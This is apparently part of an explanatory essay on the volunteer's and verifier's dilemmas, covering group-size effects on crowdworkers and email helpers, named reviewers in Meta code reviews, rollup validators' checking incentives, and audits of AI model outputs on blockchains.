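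The positive link also appears outside workplaces. Hillenbrand and Winter (2017), in *Volunteering under Population Uncertainty*, found it among 438 participants in a Bonn laboratory, where volunteering cost €4 or €5 and secured €10 for everyone in the group. Participants who thought their own choice was more likely to be decisive volunteered less. That experiment involved no employer and no useful work, so conditional volunteering alone can't explain why group size matters in many laboratory games but didn't matter on Clickworker.

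The Bonn participants volunteered 53% of the time when they knew only that their group had two, three or four members, compared with 41% when they knew it had exactly three. Not knowing the size should increase volunteering, because a player might be in a very small group. In their first online experiment, Hillenbrand and colleagues also gave half of the teams a range, such as 2 to 4 or 200 to 400 people, but this made no difference. The online workers seem to have thought less about the game and more about whether to do the job.

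### When the ratings have no further use

One possible reason is that the job had a purpose. The researchers had told workers that rating the comments would help them understand the forum's users, and they did use such ratings in studies of hate speech. To test this, Hillenbrand and colleagues ran a follow-up with 338 people in teams of 3 or 30. Just before the decision, they reminded some participants that the ratings would be used for research. They told the others that nobody would use the second round of ratings, which left the bonus as the only reason to volunteer.

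| Use of the second ratings | Volunteered in teams of 3 | Volunteered in teams of 30 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 72.7% | 64.1% | 8.6 points (p > 0.1) |
| None | 71.9% | 55.1% | 16.8 points (p < 0.05) |

Team size had a statistically significant effect only when the ratings had no use. Hillenbrand and colleagues take this as a sign that people think less strategically when their ratings have a purpose, basing the decision to volunteer more on the work itself and less on how many others could do it.

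The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Volunteering fell in both rows, and the article reports no test of whether it fell further in the second. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had around 85 people, and chance could easily produce an eight-point gap between the two falls. Across both rows, volunteering dropped from about 72% to 60%, which would be unlikely if team size had no effect. The follow-up may therefore have found a general group-size effect that the larger experiments did not.

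It differed from them in another way that could explain the result. Participants had to answer questions about the rules and then saw the correct answers, which may have made them notice that they could earn the bonus without doing the work. If so, a bank's reviewers might volunteer less as they learned how the queue worked, even if they still considered the work important.

Giving the work a purpose also did not make people more willing to volunteer overall. In teams of three, people volunteered at almost the same rate whether or not anyone would use the ratings. But *Getting Gig Workers to Do More by Doing Good* (Burbano, 2019) found that a message about the employer's charitable giving made workers on two other online labour platforms more willing to do extra work. That message was about the employer's generosity, not the usefulness of the work.

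Even after the larger fall in the follow-up, the employer would still have had a volunteer. If 55% of people volunteer, a team of 30 is practically certain to include at least one.

### Duty, image and the bonuses of others

Workers may also have volunteered to avoid looking lazy, either to the employer or to themselves. The researchers had promised that the decision would not affect anyone's reputation on the website, but they still checked whether people who often worked there, and so had more to lose, behaved differently. In the 2022 version, Hillenbrand and colleagues report that these people volunteered only slightly more, and that differences in platform experience did not explain why team size had no effect. This makes fear of a bad rating an unlikely explanation, but workers may still have volunteered because they wanted to think well of themselves.

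A sense of duty predicted volunteering almost as strongly as beliefs did. Agreeing that one makes more effort when many people benefit also predicted it, though less strongly, and this link was stronger in the larger teams. A worker who cares about her teammates' earnings and overestimates her chance of being pivotal could see 299 other bonuses as a good reason to volunteer. However, the researchers asked these questions after the decision, so people may have chosen answers that fitted what they had just done.

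### From thirty comments to a review queue

Each worker decided only once whether to volunteer, as in the one-shot laboratory games, so she could not learn from experience how rarely her effort was needed. If the 158 volunteers in a team of 300 learned that one would have been enough, many would presumably not volunteer again.

The experiment also provides little evidence about fatigue. Workers decided whether to volunteer after a single round of comments, and about a third of those who opened the job dropped out before finishing that round. People who found the work tedious may therefore have left before anyone asked them to volunteer. Review staff who are tired of the work are more likely to stay and skip files.

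The bonus doubled a worker's pay for the job, which is more than reviewers usually gain when a colleague checks. A bank employee, for example, earns the same salary whether or not anyone reads a file, so she may be more like the lone workers who got no bonus. If three people each volunteer 27% of the time, nobody volunteers 39% of the time, even if having colleagues doesn't make each of them less likely to do so.

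The main results count people who agreed to do a second round, whether or not they did it well. Everyone would get the bonus if somebody completed that round, and the instructions set no standard of accuracy. Hillenbrand and colleagues mention that the fastest first round took 1.5 minutes, or three seconds per comment, even though each comment had four questions. A volunteer who worked at that speed in the second round would still have earned everyone the bonus, just as an employee can sign off a loan file without reading it.

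## Code reviews sent to a team or to a named engineer

The employer on Clickworker never assigned the second round to a particular worker. Companies can usually assign a task to a named person, and Meta has tested whether doing so makes a difference in code reviews.

An engineer at Meta submits a proposed software change, which the company calls a diff, with a summary and an account of how she tested it. She can ask individual colleagues to review it, with help from software that recommends names, or send it to a whole team. The reviewers get an email or chat message, and may comment or ask for changes before they accept or reject the diff. Once one reviewer accepts it, the diff goes on to further testing and then into use.

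Authors send code to a team when they don't mind which member reviews it or don't know whom to ask. Meta keeps its code in one shared repository, so engineers often change code that another team maintains.

A team review resembles a volunteer's dilemma, since one reviewer is enough and each has her own work to do. But a diff waits until somebody accepts it, unlike a refusal letter from the bank, which goes out whether or not anyone has read the file. If every reviewer leaves the diff to the others, the main result is delay. This is closer to Campos-Mercade's timed experiment, in which people in larger groups waited longer before helping.

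### Adding one name to a team review

*Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial, run in spring 2023, with 12,500 diff authors split evenly between two conditions. The trial randomised by author, so all of one author's diffs got the same treatment. In the control condition, a diff addressed only to a team went to that team as before. In the treatment condition, the system also assigned such a diff to one engineer, drawn at random from the recommender's top three.

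| Outcome | What it measures | Effect of naming an engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Time in review (the goal) | Time a diff spends waiting for review or under review, excluding the author's own reworking | 11.6% less (p < 0.01) |
| Time spent (a guardrail) | Time reviewers spend on the diff's page | No significant change (p = 0.37) |

A guardrail is an outcome that the experimenters do not want to make worse. Here they wanted to check that named engineers were not approving diffs after a glance. When Meta announced the new system, one developer worried that it would take reviewers' time away from other diffs. Rigby and colleagues then found no significant change in time in review for diffs that already had a named reviewer.

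The trial aimed to speed up reviews and did not measure how many defects reviewers found. Time spent on the page is at best an indirect sign of care. The trial therefore shows that naming somebody gets a review done sooner, but not that it makes the review better.

The gain was moderate: a review that would have taken ten hours would take about eight hours and fifty minutes. The true gain from naming somebody on every diff could be smaller, because the same engineers could receive diffs from authors in both conditions. If they dealt first with the diffs that named them, the control group's diffs would have waited longer than usual, making the gain look larger. The check on other diffs doesn't rule this out, since it covered only those with a named reviewer.

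### Emails to one person or to several

Barron and Yechiam, whose online requests for help Stalder cited, posed as a student in 2002 and emailed 240 people at the Technion, a university in Haifa, to ask whether it had a biology faculty. Some recipients saw only their own address on the email, while others saw four more. Half of the group recipients did not reply, according to The Tribune's *E-mail individually for better response* (2002). A blog post, HashOut's *spamming wont get answer* (2007), reports a 64% reply rate for single recipients and adds that they were twice as likely to be "very helpful".

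If five people each reply with probability 50%, independently, there is a 3% chance that nobody replies, compared with 36% for a single recipient. A very helpful reply would also be more likely from the group of five, although each member was only half as likely as a single recipient to send one.

Blair, Thompson and Wuensch (2005), in *Electronic Helping Behavior*, tested more group sizes with 400 graduate students, 100 in each condition. A supposed fellow student asked for the address of the university library's website. The other recipients were invented, so the table's last column is calculated for hypothetical groups.

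| Recipients shown on the email | Replied | Gave the fullest help | Probability that nobody replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 15% | 62% |
| 2 | 33% | 13% | 45% |
| 15 | 14% | 4% | 10% |
| 50 | 14% | 6% | Under 0.1% |

People in larger groups gave the fullest help less often, but only because fewer of them replied. Blair and colleagues found no sign that group size affected how much help people gave when they did reply. The Technion result was somewhat different, with a wider gap in very helpful replies than in replies overall. The finding is closer to that of Meta's trial, in which naming an engineer changed the delay but not the time spent on each diff.

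These experiments compare a small group with a large one, whereas Meta kept the team and added a name. A closer parallel is a 2000 study by Markey, which Blair and colleagues describe. Someone working with the researcher entered 400 chat rooms, each with between 2 and 19 other people present, and asked how to look up a user's profile. When he asked the whole room, help took longer to arrive in fuller rooms. The delay was almost unrelated to the number present when he asked one person by name. Markey did not assign people to rooms at random, so other differences between the rooms may partly explain the results.

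### How a name can settle who checks

Naming a reviewer can determine which single-checker equilibrium a team reaches. Suppose a diff goes to Anna, Ben and Carla, and the system names Anna. Ben and Carla expect her to review it, so they get on with their own work. Anna expects this, so she is certain that nobody will review the diff unless she does, which makes the review worth the effort to her.

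On this explanation, the name works by making one equilibrium stand out from the others as a focal point, without changing anyone's payoffs. Any other signal that everyone understood would work as well, such as a rota or a coloured dot beside one person's name.

However, the signal must be public. If Anna alone got a private request to review the diff, Ben and Carla would still be deciding whether to leave it to somebody else, and Anna would have no more reason than before to expect them to skip it.

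If this is how naming works, Anna's colleagues should do less once the system names her. Rigby and colleagues did not report who did the reviews in their trial, but there is some evidence from GitHub, a website where developers share and review code. Projects there can add a CODEOWNERS file listing the people responsible for each part of the code, and GitHub then automatically requests their reviews. *Automated Code Review Assignments* (2025) compares the year before projects adopted such a file with the year after. Listed owners did 26% more review work per pull request (a proposed change). Unlisted developers whom the researchers counted as owners because of their contributions did 20% less.

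The game predicts this division of labour, but projects chose when to adopt a file, and some may have done so because certain developers were already taking over the reviewing. The effect on speed was less clear than at Meta. The trend in the time taken to merge a change (make it part of the project) bent downwards in 19.3% of projects and upwards in 13%.

The volunteer's dilemma also predicts that people should hold back only where one answer is enough. Blair and colleagues describe an earlier study by Lewis and others that used the same four group sizes but asked people to fill in a survey, for which a researcher usually wants many responses. The response rate did not depend on group size, which fits the prediction. But Yechiam and Barron also sent out a survey, and about 17% of people opened it when contacted individually, compared with 6% when contacted through a mailing list. Some people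 evidently hold back even when their answer would not duplicate anyone else's.

### Attention, expertise and pressure

Named engineers at Meta may simply have been more likely to notice the request. Engineers who receive many team notifications could learn to ignore them, and a message addressed to one person stands out. The trial cannot rule this out because naming an engineer also changed how the request reached them.

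But visibility can't be the whole reason people hold back in groups. Blair and colleagues' students each got the email in their own inbox, however many other names were on it. The Psychologist, a British magazine, describes a laboratory game in which players learned, by loudspeaker or private messenger, that a merchant needed help. When the loudspeaker was used, everyone heard the request and knew the others had too, but players were still less likely to help in groups of five than in pairs.

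The system may also have found a better reviewer than the team would have. The engineer was among the top three candidates from a recommender that gave most weight to how long a candidate had spent looking at the author's earlier diffs and how many reviews she had been assigned. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research in which familiarity with the code was among the strongest predictors of how many defects reviewers found, and it also affected how long reviews took.

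Meta's first experiment, on 82,000 diffs, provides some evidence against this explanation. A new recommender included someone who actually reviewed the diff among its top three suggestions 73% of the time, up from 59%, yet time in review did not change significantly. But authors could ignore the suggestions, and they clicked on one for only about 20% of diffs with the new recommender and 17% with the old. The better suggestions may therefore have rarely changed who reviewed a diff. A more direct test would be to name a random team member and see whether reviews still got faster.

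The recommender's accuracy also suggests how naming a reviewer could speed up a review without changing who does it. The people the recommender ranks highest are often those who would have reviewed the diff anyway. If three such people are each waiting to see whether another will start, naming any one of them ends the wait.

The effect of social pressure is harder to separate from that of the game. Once Anna's name is on the diff, colleagues know whom to blame for a delay, which gives her a new reason not to skip it. This could persuade even an engineer who would not have reviewed the diff if left alone with it. Her colleagues could then leave the review to her because they expected her to give in, so the shift in work on GitHub also fits this explanation.

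Names can have an effect even when they don't single anyone out. Fatkin and Lansdown (2017), in *[Insert name here]*, had 176 students each send a Facebook message asking one, three, six or nine friends to complete a survey. Some messages greeted every friend by name, and others said "Hi" or "Hi all".

| Friends who got the message | Responded when greeted by name | Responded without names |
|---|---|---|
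| 1 | 21% | 19% |
| 3 | 27% | 18% |
| 6 | 20% | 6% |
| 9 | 23% | 8% |

Greeting all nine friends by name seems to have prevented the drop in larger groups, even though it doesn't settle which of them should respond. The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. A test of whether names mattered more in larger groups was not significant, and Fatkin and Lansdown treated all 471 recipients as independent, although friends who got the same message may have behaved alike.

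An appeal to altruism may also get people to help without naming anyone. Scaffidi Abbate, Misuraca and colleagues (2022), in *Prosocial priming and bystander effect in an online context*, emailed students in Palermo to ask for a professor's slides. When the request was plain, 18 of 50 students helped if they were the only recipient, and 5 of 40 helped if the email showed 14 others. With a message about altruism and solidarity added, 16 of 41 sole recipients helped, as did 19 of 44 students in the group condition.

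Naming several engineers could show whether naming a reviewer works through pressure or by settling who acts. If it works through pressure, each of three named engineers should be more likely to review the diff. If it works by settling who acts, the three should face the same problem the team had. *The Impact of Human Factors on the Participation Decision of Reviewers* (2018) reports that the number of reviewers who ignore an invitation rises with the number invited, but that would happen even if group size had no effect on anyone. If each person ignores one invitation in five, the average number who ignore it rises from 0.2 with one invited reviewer to 1 with five.

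The same article cites research by Kononenko and others in which changes with more invited reviewers tended to have more defects, and it advises developers not to invite many people. This finding concerns defects rather than speed, but developers may well invite more reviewers to changes that are already riskier.

Coordination probably explains part of Meta's result, since naming one person is a direct way to end a wait. The trial cannot show how much of the 11.6% came from coordination rather than from attention, expertise or pressure.

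### Who reviews code written by AI

No published study appears to have compared sending AI-written code to a team for review with sending it to a named engineer. Research from 2026 does show who reviews such code on GitHub, where AI agents now submit pull requests.

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Of the rest, AI agents alone reviewed 59%, humans alone 10%, and both together 31%. Humans therefore reviewed about 16% of all the pull requests, alone or with AI agents.

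In projects that had pull requests from both AI agents and humans, people took part in reviewing 30% of the AI-written ones and 31% of the human-written ones, so the figure above is not clear evidence that people avoid reviewing AI-written code. However, about 26% of human comments on the AI-written code were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a test, compared with under 2% on human-written code. Duma and colleagues also counted remarks as short as "thanks" as human review, so a recorded review doesn't necessarily mean that anyone examined the code.

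Independent review seems rarer for AI-written code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the pull request's author was the only human reviewer for 40.1% of agent-written changes and 21.5% of human-written ones. A single other person reviewed 4.6% of agent-written changes and 18.7% of human-written ones, and several people reviewed 20.8% and 29.3%.

Outside reviewers may skip checking code when they think a human co-author has already checked it. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of merged pull requests produced by a human working with AI had no outside review or comment. Only 1.3% of pull requests by AI alone closed without a comment or review from anyone in the project. The difference could also be because, as the researchers suggest, the joint pull requests mostly dealt with easy tasks.

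## Blockchain validators watching for a false claim

On some blockchains, a wrong result can be an attempted theft, and a thief has more reason to try when checks are rare. By contrast, an engineer who expects nobody to review her code doesn't usually put a bug in it on purpose.

A blockchain is a public record that many computers store in identical copies. Calculations on it are expensive because every computer repeats them. In an optimistic rollup, one party, the asserter, does the calculations elsewhere, posts the result on the blockchain and puts down a deposit. The result stands unless somebody objects within a set period, usually a week. Validators are people or companies running the same software, who can repeat the calculations and object if the result is wrong. The asserter then loses the deposit. One honest check is enough to stop a false claim, however many validators there are.

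Checking costs money, and a validator that finds nothing wrong usually earns nothing. A validator therefore does better not to check when nobody cheats, but if no validator checks, the asserter can post a false result and take the users' money. This problem is called the verifier's dilemma, a name that Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *One Node, Two Roles*, credit to work by Luu and others in 2015. Base and Arbitrum, the two largest optimistic rollups, now let anyone be a validator, but that doesn't give anyone an incentive to check.

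Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, worked out how much checking and cheating to expect. Both were at Offchain Labs, the company that develops Arbitrum. Their example uses these amounts:

- A check costs a validator c, or $1.
- The asserter's deposit, R, is $1 million. Validators that catch a false claim share it.
- A successful cheat gains U, or $1 billion, which is all the money in the rollup.
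- Each validator has put down L, or $100,000, and loses it if a false claim gets through.

### How often validators check and asserters cheat

Validators cannot be certain to check in equilibrium. If they were, no asserter would cheat, and they would have no reason to go on checking. Both sides therefore use mixed strategies: each validator checks with probability p, and the asserter posts a false claim with probability q. With one validator, the two rates follow from two comparisons:

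1. A false claim gains the asserter U if nobody checks and costs it R if somebody does, while an honest claim gains it nothing. The asserter is indifferent when the no-check probability times U equals the probability of a check times R. The no-check probability is therefore R/(R + U).
2. If the claim is false, a validator that checks gains R and one that doesn't loses L. The validator is indifferent when qR − c = −qL, so q = c/(R + L).

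With the example's figures, the validator skips about one claim in 1,000, and about one claim in 1.1 million is false. A theft succeeds only if the validator skips a false claim, which has a probability of 9.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one in 1.1 billion.

The rate of checking and the rate of false claims each depend mainly on what the opposing side stands to gain or lose. If checks cost ten times as much, the validator would check just as often, but false claims would be ten times as common. In the volunteer's dilemma, where no adversary responds, a higher cost makes people check less.

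Raising the deposit makes cheating riskier, so fewer checks are needed to deter it, but it also increases the reward for a check, so fewer false claims are needed to make checking worthwhile. With one validator, an undetected false claim is most likely when R is the square root of U × L, or $10 million here. Arbitrum's actual deposit, which Anchuri and colleagues put at about $9.8 million, happens to be close to that, although with the example's other figures, the risk at that deposit is only 8% higher than at $1 million.

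Landis (2023), in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups*, also finds that honest assertions and constant checking are not stable together. The model has a single validator, which can object without checking but loses its stake if the objection is wrong.

Real rollups may be safer than this. Landis points out that frequent users may run a validator to protect their own transactions, and Mamageishvili and Felten expect altruism or concern for reputation to lead some validators to check. If these checks alone kept the probability that nobody checks below one in 1,000, cheating would be unprofitable.

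### Why more validators bring more false claims

The asserter cares only about whether anybody checks, so its comparison is the same with any number of validators. In the equilibrium where all n validators check at the same rate, (1 − p)^n still equals R/(R + U), which gives p = 1 − (R/(R + U))^(1/n). Each validator checks less often as the group grows, but the no-check probability stays at 0.1%. If it rose, asserters would cheat more, and validators would then check more often because they would have a better chance of catching a false claim.

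The rate of false claims does change, because the validators that catch one have to share the deposit. A group of twelve makes 5.3 checks per claim on average, so a check that exposes a false claim earns about $190,000 instead of $1 million. False claims must then be more than five times as common to make a $1 check worthwhile. The formula is

q = c / [R(1 − (1 − p)^n)/(np) + L(1 − p)^(n−1)].

The first term in the brackets is a checking validator's average share of the deposit when the claim is false. The second is the stake it saves if nobody else checks.

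| Validators | Checking rate of each | False claims per million | Undetected false claims per billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 96.8% | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 90.0% | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 68.4% | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 12 | 43.8% | 5.3 | 5.2 |

Going from one validator to twelve makes undetected cheating almost six times as common, even though the twelve together do more than five times as much checking. The paper's worked example gives a failure probability of 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ for twelve validators, which is about a thousand times too high. The example assumes a $100,000 fine for validators who skip checking a false claim that somebody else catches. The formula gives 3.4 × 10⁻⁹ with that fine and 5.2 × 10⁻⁹ without it.

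Nearly all the increase comes from sharing the reward. If every validator that caught a false claim received the full $1 million, undetected cheating would be only about 10% more common with twelve validators than with one. But a $1 million deposit cannot cover $1 million for each of five winners. Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, find a similar constraint when a fair draw picks a single winner among the challengers. The reward must then grow with the number of challengers, because each pays to look for the fraud and most get nothing.

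Mamageishvili and Felten recommend using as few validators as possible, but acknowledge that more than one may be needed because some will go offline. If a lone validator went offline without the asserter noticing, every false claim would get through, which is about 909 per billion claims. If two of twelve validators went offline without the asserter noticing, about 17 false claims per billion claims would get through. A designer who worries more about outages than about incentives might well prefer twelve validators.

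A larger group can also avoid the extra cheating if only one member ever checks. Liu and Zeng (2024), in *Games in Public Announcement*, show that two validators can reach an equilibrium in which one sometimes checks and the other never does, if the penalty for missing a false claim is not too large. With the example's figures, false claims would then be as rare as with one validator.

Validators would probably not find any of these equilibria through experience. Arbitrum's asserters post about one claim an hour, and at that rate even twelve validators would encounter a false one only about once in 22 years. The model is more useful for showing the direction of the incentives than for forecasting.

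### Planting false claims

Posting false claims on purpose can keep validators checking. Mamageishvili and Felten show that a single validator will check every claim if the fraction of false claims exceeds c/(R + L). An ordinary asserter would lose its deposit on each false claim, so the rollup's designer has to post them. In the example this costs the designer about 91 cents per claim, nearly as much as the validator spends on checking, so the designer is in effect paying for the checks.

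With more validators, the designer has to plant false claims more often. If all twelve check, each receives a twelfth of the deposit, so checking is worthwhile for all of them only if at least 12 claims per million are false. At one claim an hour, that is one planted claim every nine and a half years. Few validators would stay long enough to see one, so they would have to trust that the designer was planting them. Validators would find this easier to believe if the designer planted claims more often, with a smaller reward each time.

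Truebit, an earlier system for checking computations, was designed to plant one error in every thousand tasks. According to *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019), the party solving the chosen task has to submit a wrong answer, and those who report it receive a jackpot. If a check costs $1, each checker's jackpot has to average at least $1,000 to cover the cost of checking a thousand tasks.

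Landis raises two practical objections. Somebody has to pay for the lost deposits, and if only parties linked to the rollup's foundation plant errors, validators might check only those parties' claims. An employer who planted wrong decisions in a review queue would have the same problem if reviewers could recognise the planted ones. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposes dropping planted errors and requiring several solvers to each submit an answer. They would share the reward if they agreed, so nobody could get paid for staying silent.

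### Asking validators to prove that they checked

The other remedy in Mamageishvili and Felten is to require validators, at random, to prove that they have done the calculation. The asserter first posts the result in scrambled form. A validator that has done the calculation combines the result with its own secret key to get a number, and must respond if the number is below a threshold. A validator that hasn't done the calculation cannot tell whether it must respond. If it fails to respond when required, the asserter can expose it, and the validator loses its stake.

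Suppose a validator has to respond to a share t of claims, and the payment for each response just covers the cost of sending it. Checking costs c per claim, while not checking costs tL on average. The validator will check every claim if t is above c/L, which is one claim in 100,000 in the example. If the payment is w and sending a response costs k, the condition becomes t > c/(w − k + L).

This condition does not depend on the number of validators, because one validator's check does not protect another that skipped its own. Validators no longer have an incentive to free ride, and because they all check, there is no longer an incentive to cheat.

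When there are no false claims to catch, validators still need payments that cover their checks and the return they could get by investing their stakes elsewhere. At 5% a year, a $100,000 stake would earn about 57 cents an hour, so with one claim an hour and a $1 check, each validator needs about $1.57 per claim. Twelve validators need about $19 per claim, while the expected theft in the mixed equilibrium is only about $5. The guarantee may still be worth buying, because losing $1 billion at once would do more harm than the $5 average reflects.

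*Looking for Attention* (Lee, 2025) proposes a version that tests at most one randomly chosen validator per claim. Each validator is then less likely to be tested as the group grows, so the share of claims with a test has to rise in proportion to the number of validators. With ten validators, a 14-cent check and a $498 penalty, testing on 0.28% of claims is enough. At one claim every ten minutes, each validator would face a test about every 25 days, often enough to learn that the tests are real.

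Landis considers having the blockchain's own software recheck a random share of the asserter's results. To deter cheating, that share must exceed U/(U + R), where U is what the asserter gains by cheating and R is what it loses if caught. In the example, the asserter risks $1 million to gain $1 billion, so the share must exceed 99.9%. Random checks on validators can be far less frequent, because a validator that skips a check risks $100,000 to save $1. As an alternative to rechecking the asserter, Landis proposes hiding rewards in the data where only a proper check would find them.

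A weakness of paying for attention is that one operator can register as several validators, do the calculation once and respond for all of them. Anchuri and colleagues estimate that running an Arbitrum node costs about $1.00 an hour and that each registration adds $0.91 under one proposed scheme. If the total reward does not fall as registrations increase, they find that at most two operators can coexist with one registration each, because with more than two, an existing operator would profit by registering again. Making each proof sixteen times longer raises the limit to 29.

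### Checking the output of AI models

*opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) applies the same game to machine learning. A provider runs an AI model and posts the output on a blockchain, and validators can rerun the model and object. If a validator objects, the two sides narrow the dispute to a single step of the calculation, which the blockchain can check with little computation. The provider again cheats with probability c/(R + L) in equilibrium.

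The paper also calculates that ten validators, each malicious with probability 50%, keep the system secure 99.9% of the time. Like the calculation for backup pumps, this one assumes fixed behaviour, so it leaves out the verifier's dilemma.

Conway and colleagues also address the dilemma with random demands for proof. If a validator has to respond with probability t and pays a penalty G for failing to, it always checks when tG > c, where c is the cost of checking. In their example, running the model costs $0.001, and they set t at 0.1% and G at $1, so tG only equals c. Blockchain fees and interest on the locked deposit come to $0.002 per request, which is twice the cost of running the model, although they call it very low.

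Such a test works only if the result is hard to guess. If the result were just "refuse" or "approve", a lazy validator could scramble both words the same way and see which one matched the provider's scrambled result. Delay is another drawback, since the challenge period typically lasts seven days, according to *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025).

Later designs rely less on volunteers. *TAO* (2025) combines voluntary challenges with random audits that users pay for. If the two together cover 5% of outputs and rarely make mistakes, deterring cheating requires a potential loss of more than about $20 for every $1 a provider could save by secretly running a cheaper model. In *EigenAI* (2026), randomly chosen participants repeat some of the provider's work, but the provider can lose its stake only through a formal challenge. *VeriLLM* (2025) requires checkers to commit to their calculations before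 they learn which parts they must reveal, so they cannot approve an output without running the model.

Deterrents like these may weaken over time. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) studies providers that lose only part of their stake when an audit catches them cheating. If each offence costs 20% of the remaining stake, the second penalty is 16% of the original stake, but cheating still saves the provider as much as before. A penalty that was just large enough at the start soon becomes too small. Shang, Yu and Chen estimate that a provider could gain between 1.5% and 8% by cheating under three existing designs, including EigenAI and VeriLLM. Taking the whole stake at the first offence would remove the problem.

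### Deliberate and accidental errors

A provider has more reason to secretly run a cheaper model when audits are rare. But the bank's AI system overlooks the severance payment whether or not anyone will read the file, so extra checkers affect the two cases differently.

Suppose the false claims in Mamageishvili and Felten's example were accidents, and two claims per million were false no matter how often validators checked. With the dollar amounts unchanged, the validators' indifference condition gives the right-hand half of this table.

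| Validators | No-check probability, deliberate | Undetected per billion, deliberate | No-check probability, accidental | Undetected per billion, accidental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.9 | 0% | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.7 | 4.1% | 82 |
| 12 | 0.1% | 5.2 | 14.8% | 296 |

When errors are accidental, the probability that nobody checks rises with the number of validators, as in the volunteer's dilemma. Accidental errors don't become more common when validators check less, so nothing makes it worthwhile for them to start checking again. A lone validator checks everything because, at two false claims per million, a $1 check is worth $2.20 to it. With twelve validators, far more errors get through than if a thief were submitting the false claims. This depends on errors being rare relative to the reward, since above 12 per million all twelve would check every claim.

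Adding reviewers doesn't change the error rate of the bank's own AI system, but it could leave more files unread. A bank that buys its decisions from an outside provider could have both more unread files and more errors, because the provider might switch to a cheaper model when audits are rare. Rerunning the promised model would expose the switch. It would not help the loan applicant if that model also overlooks severance payments, because the rerun would produce the same refusal.

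## Review rules that change the game

Rollup designers can change what validators gain by checking. An employer can also change the game its reviewers play, sometimes unintentionally, by deciding how they share the work, who takes the blame for a mistake and what they can see of one another's checks. Unless noted, the examples below keep the ten-minute check and the 40-minute stake, a cost ratio of 0.25. Under the original rules, a pair of reviewers leaves 6.3% of files unchecked and a group of three leaves 12.5%.

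Some rule changes leave only one equilibrium in which identical reviewers all behave alike, so we can prove the effect of these changes in that equilibrium. Other changes leave several plausible equilibria with very different results, so we cannot predict from mathematics alone how many files go unread.

### Sharing the work

In the original game, two reviewers who both check a file spend ten minutes each. *Cost Sharing in a Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie and Franzen, 1998) studies a version in which the volunteers split a fixed amount of work equally. Reviewers could do this by each reading part of a long file. They could also volunteer for a file and let the software pick one of them at random to read all of it. Someone who cares only about the average time she spends would be equally willing to volunteer under either arrangement, but people who dislike risk volunteer more readily when they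 split the work.

A volunteer now expects to pay only a share of c, because others may have volunteered too. The equilibrium condition becomes

(1 − p)^(n−1) = r × [1 − (1 − p)^n]/(np),

where the fraction on the right is her average share. In a pair it equals 1 − p/2, which gives p = 6/7. Each reviewer therefore volunteers for 86% of files instead of 75%, and only one file in 49 goes unread.

The table compares this rule with the original and with the one in *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies*, where extra volunteers reduce the cost much faster.

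| Reviewers | Nobody checks, full cost each | Nobody checks, equal split | Nobody checks, steeply falling cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.3% | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 4.3% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 15.7% | 5.6% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 21.4% | 8.0% | 0.6% |
| Limit as n grows | 25% | 9.7% | 0.4% |

Weesie and Franzen prove that splitting the cost among the volunteers always makes people volunteer more, but that larger groups are still more likely to have no volunteer. Each volunteer's share of the cost does not become negligible even in a huge group, because the average number of volunteers never exceeds about 2.3 at this cost ratio.

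Unlike in the original game, reviewers gain from extra colleagues under this rule. Their expected payoff rises from 34.3 minutes per file in a pair to 35.9 in a group of ten. The share of files that nobody reads quadruples over the same range, so reviewers might welcome a larger group even though it harms loan applicants.

In *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies*, each volunteer's cost is c^k when k people volunteer, where c is the ratio of a lone volunteer's cost to the stake, which is set at 1. If c is 0.25 and checking alone takes ten minutes, two checkers would spend two and a half minutes each, and three would spend less than 40 seconds each. At this ratio, the probability that nobody checks rises slightly as the group grows from two to three, then falls as it grows further. When c is 0.1, the probability falls from the start, but when c is 0.5, it rises with group size, as in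 the original game.

Help from colleagues is unlikely to make reading a loan file this much easier. The model suits burdens such as the fear of retaliation, and one of its examples is whistleblowing. If the hardest part of a review is telling a manager that the AI system is wrong, people who object together may each risk far less than someone who objects alone.

Weesie and Franzen tested equal splitting with a postal questionnaire, which 465 students in Bern completed correctly. The stake was 100 points, and volunteering cost 40 or 80.

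| Group size | Cost 40, not shared | Cost 40, shared | Cost 80, not shared | Cost 80, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46% | 66% | 21% | 53% |
| 4 | 24% | 41% | 18% | 25% |
| 8 | 24% | 22% | 15% | 29% |

Sharing the cost increased volunteering overall, although not in groups of eight at the lower cost. The predicted harm from larger groups did not appear. At the higher cost with sharing, the volunteering rates imply that 78% of pairs and 94% of groups of eight would have at least one volunteer. The researchers told students that their points would determine their payment, but sent everyone 10 francs.

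### Dividing the blame

The examples so far assume that a reviewer's stake does not depend on how many colleagues she has. Weesie and Franzen state this assumption for their results on group size. The assumption may not hold if her stake is mostly the blame she would face for a wrong refusal and her manager spreads that blame over the whole team.

Suppose n reviewers share the blame equally, so each has a stake of b/n. Each reviewer's cost ratio is then nr, and the probability that nobody checks becomes (nr)^(n/(n−1)) as long as nr is below 1.

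| Reviewers | Stake of each (minutes) | Cost ratio | Checking rate | Nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.25 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 20 | 0.50 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 13.3 | 0.75 | 13% | 65% |
| 4 | 10 | 1.00 | 0% | 100% |

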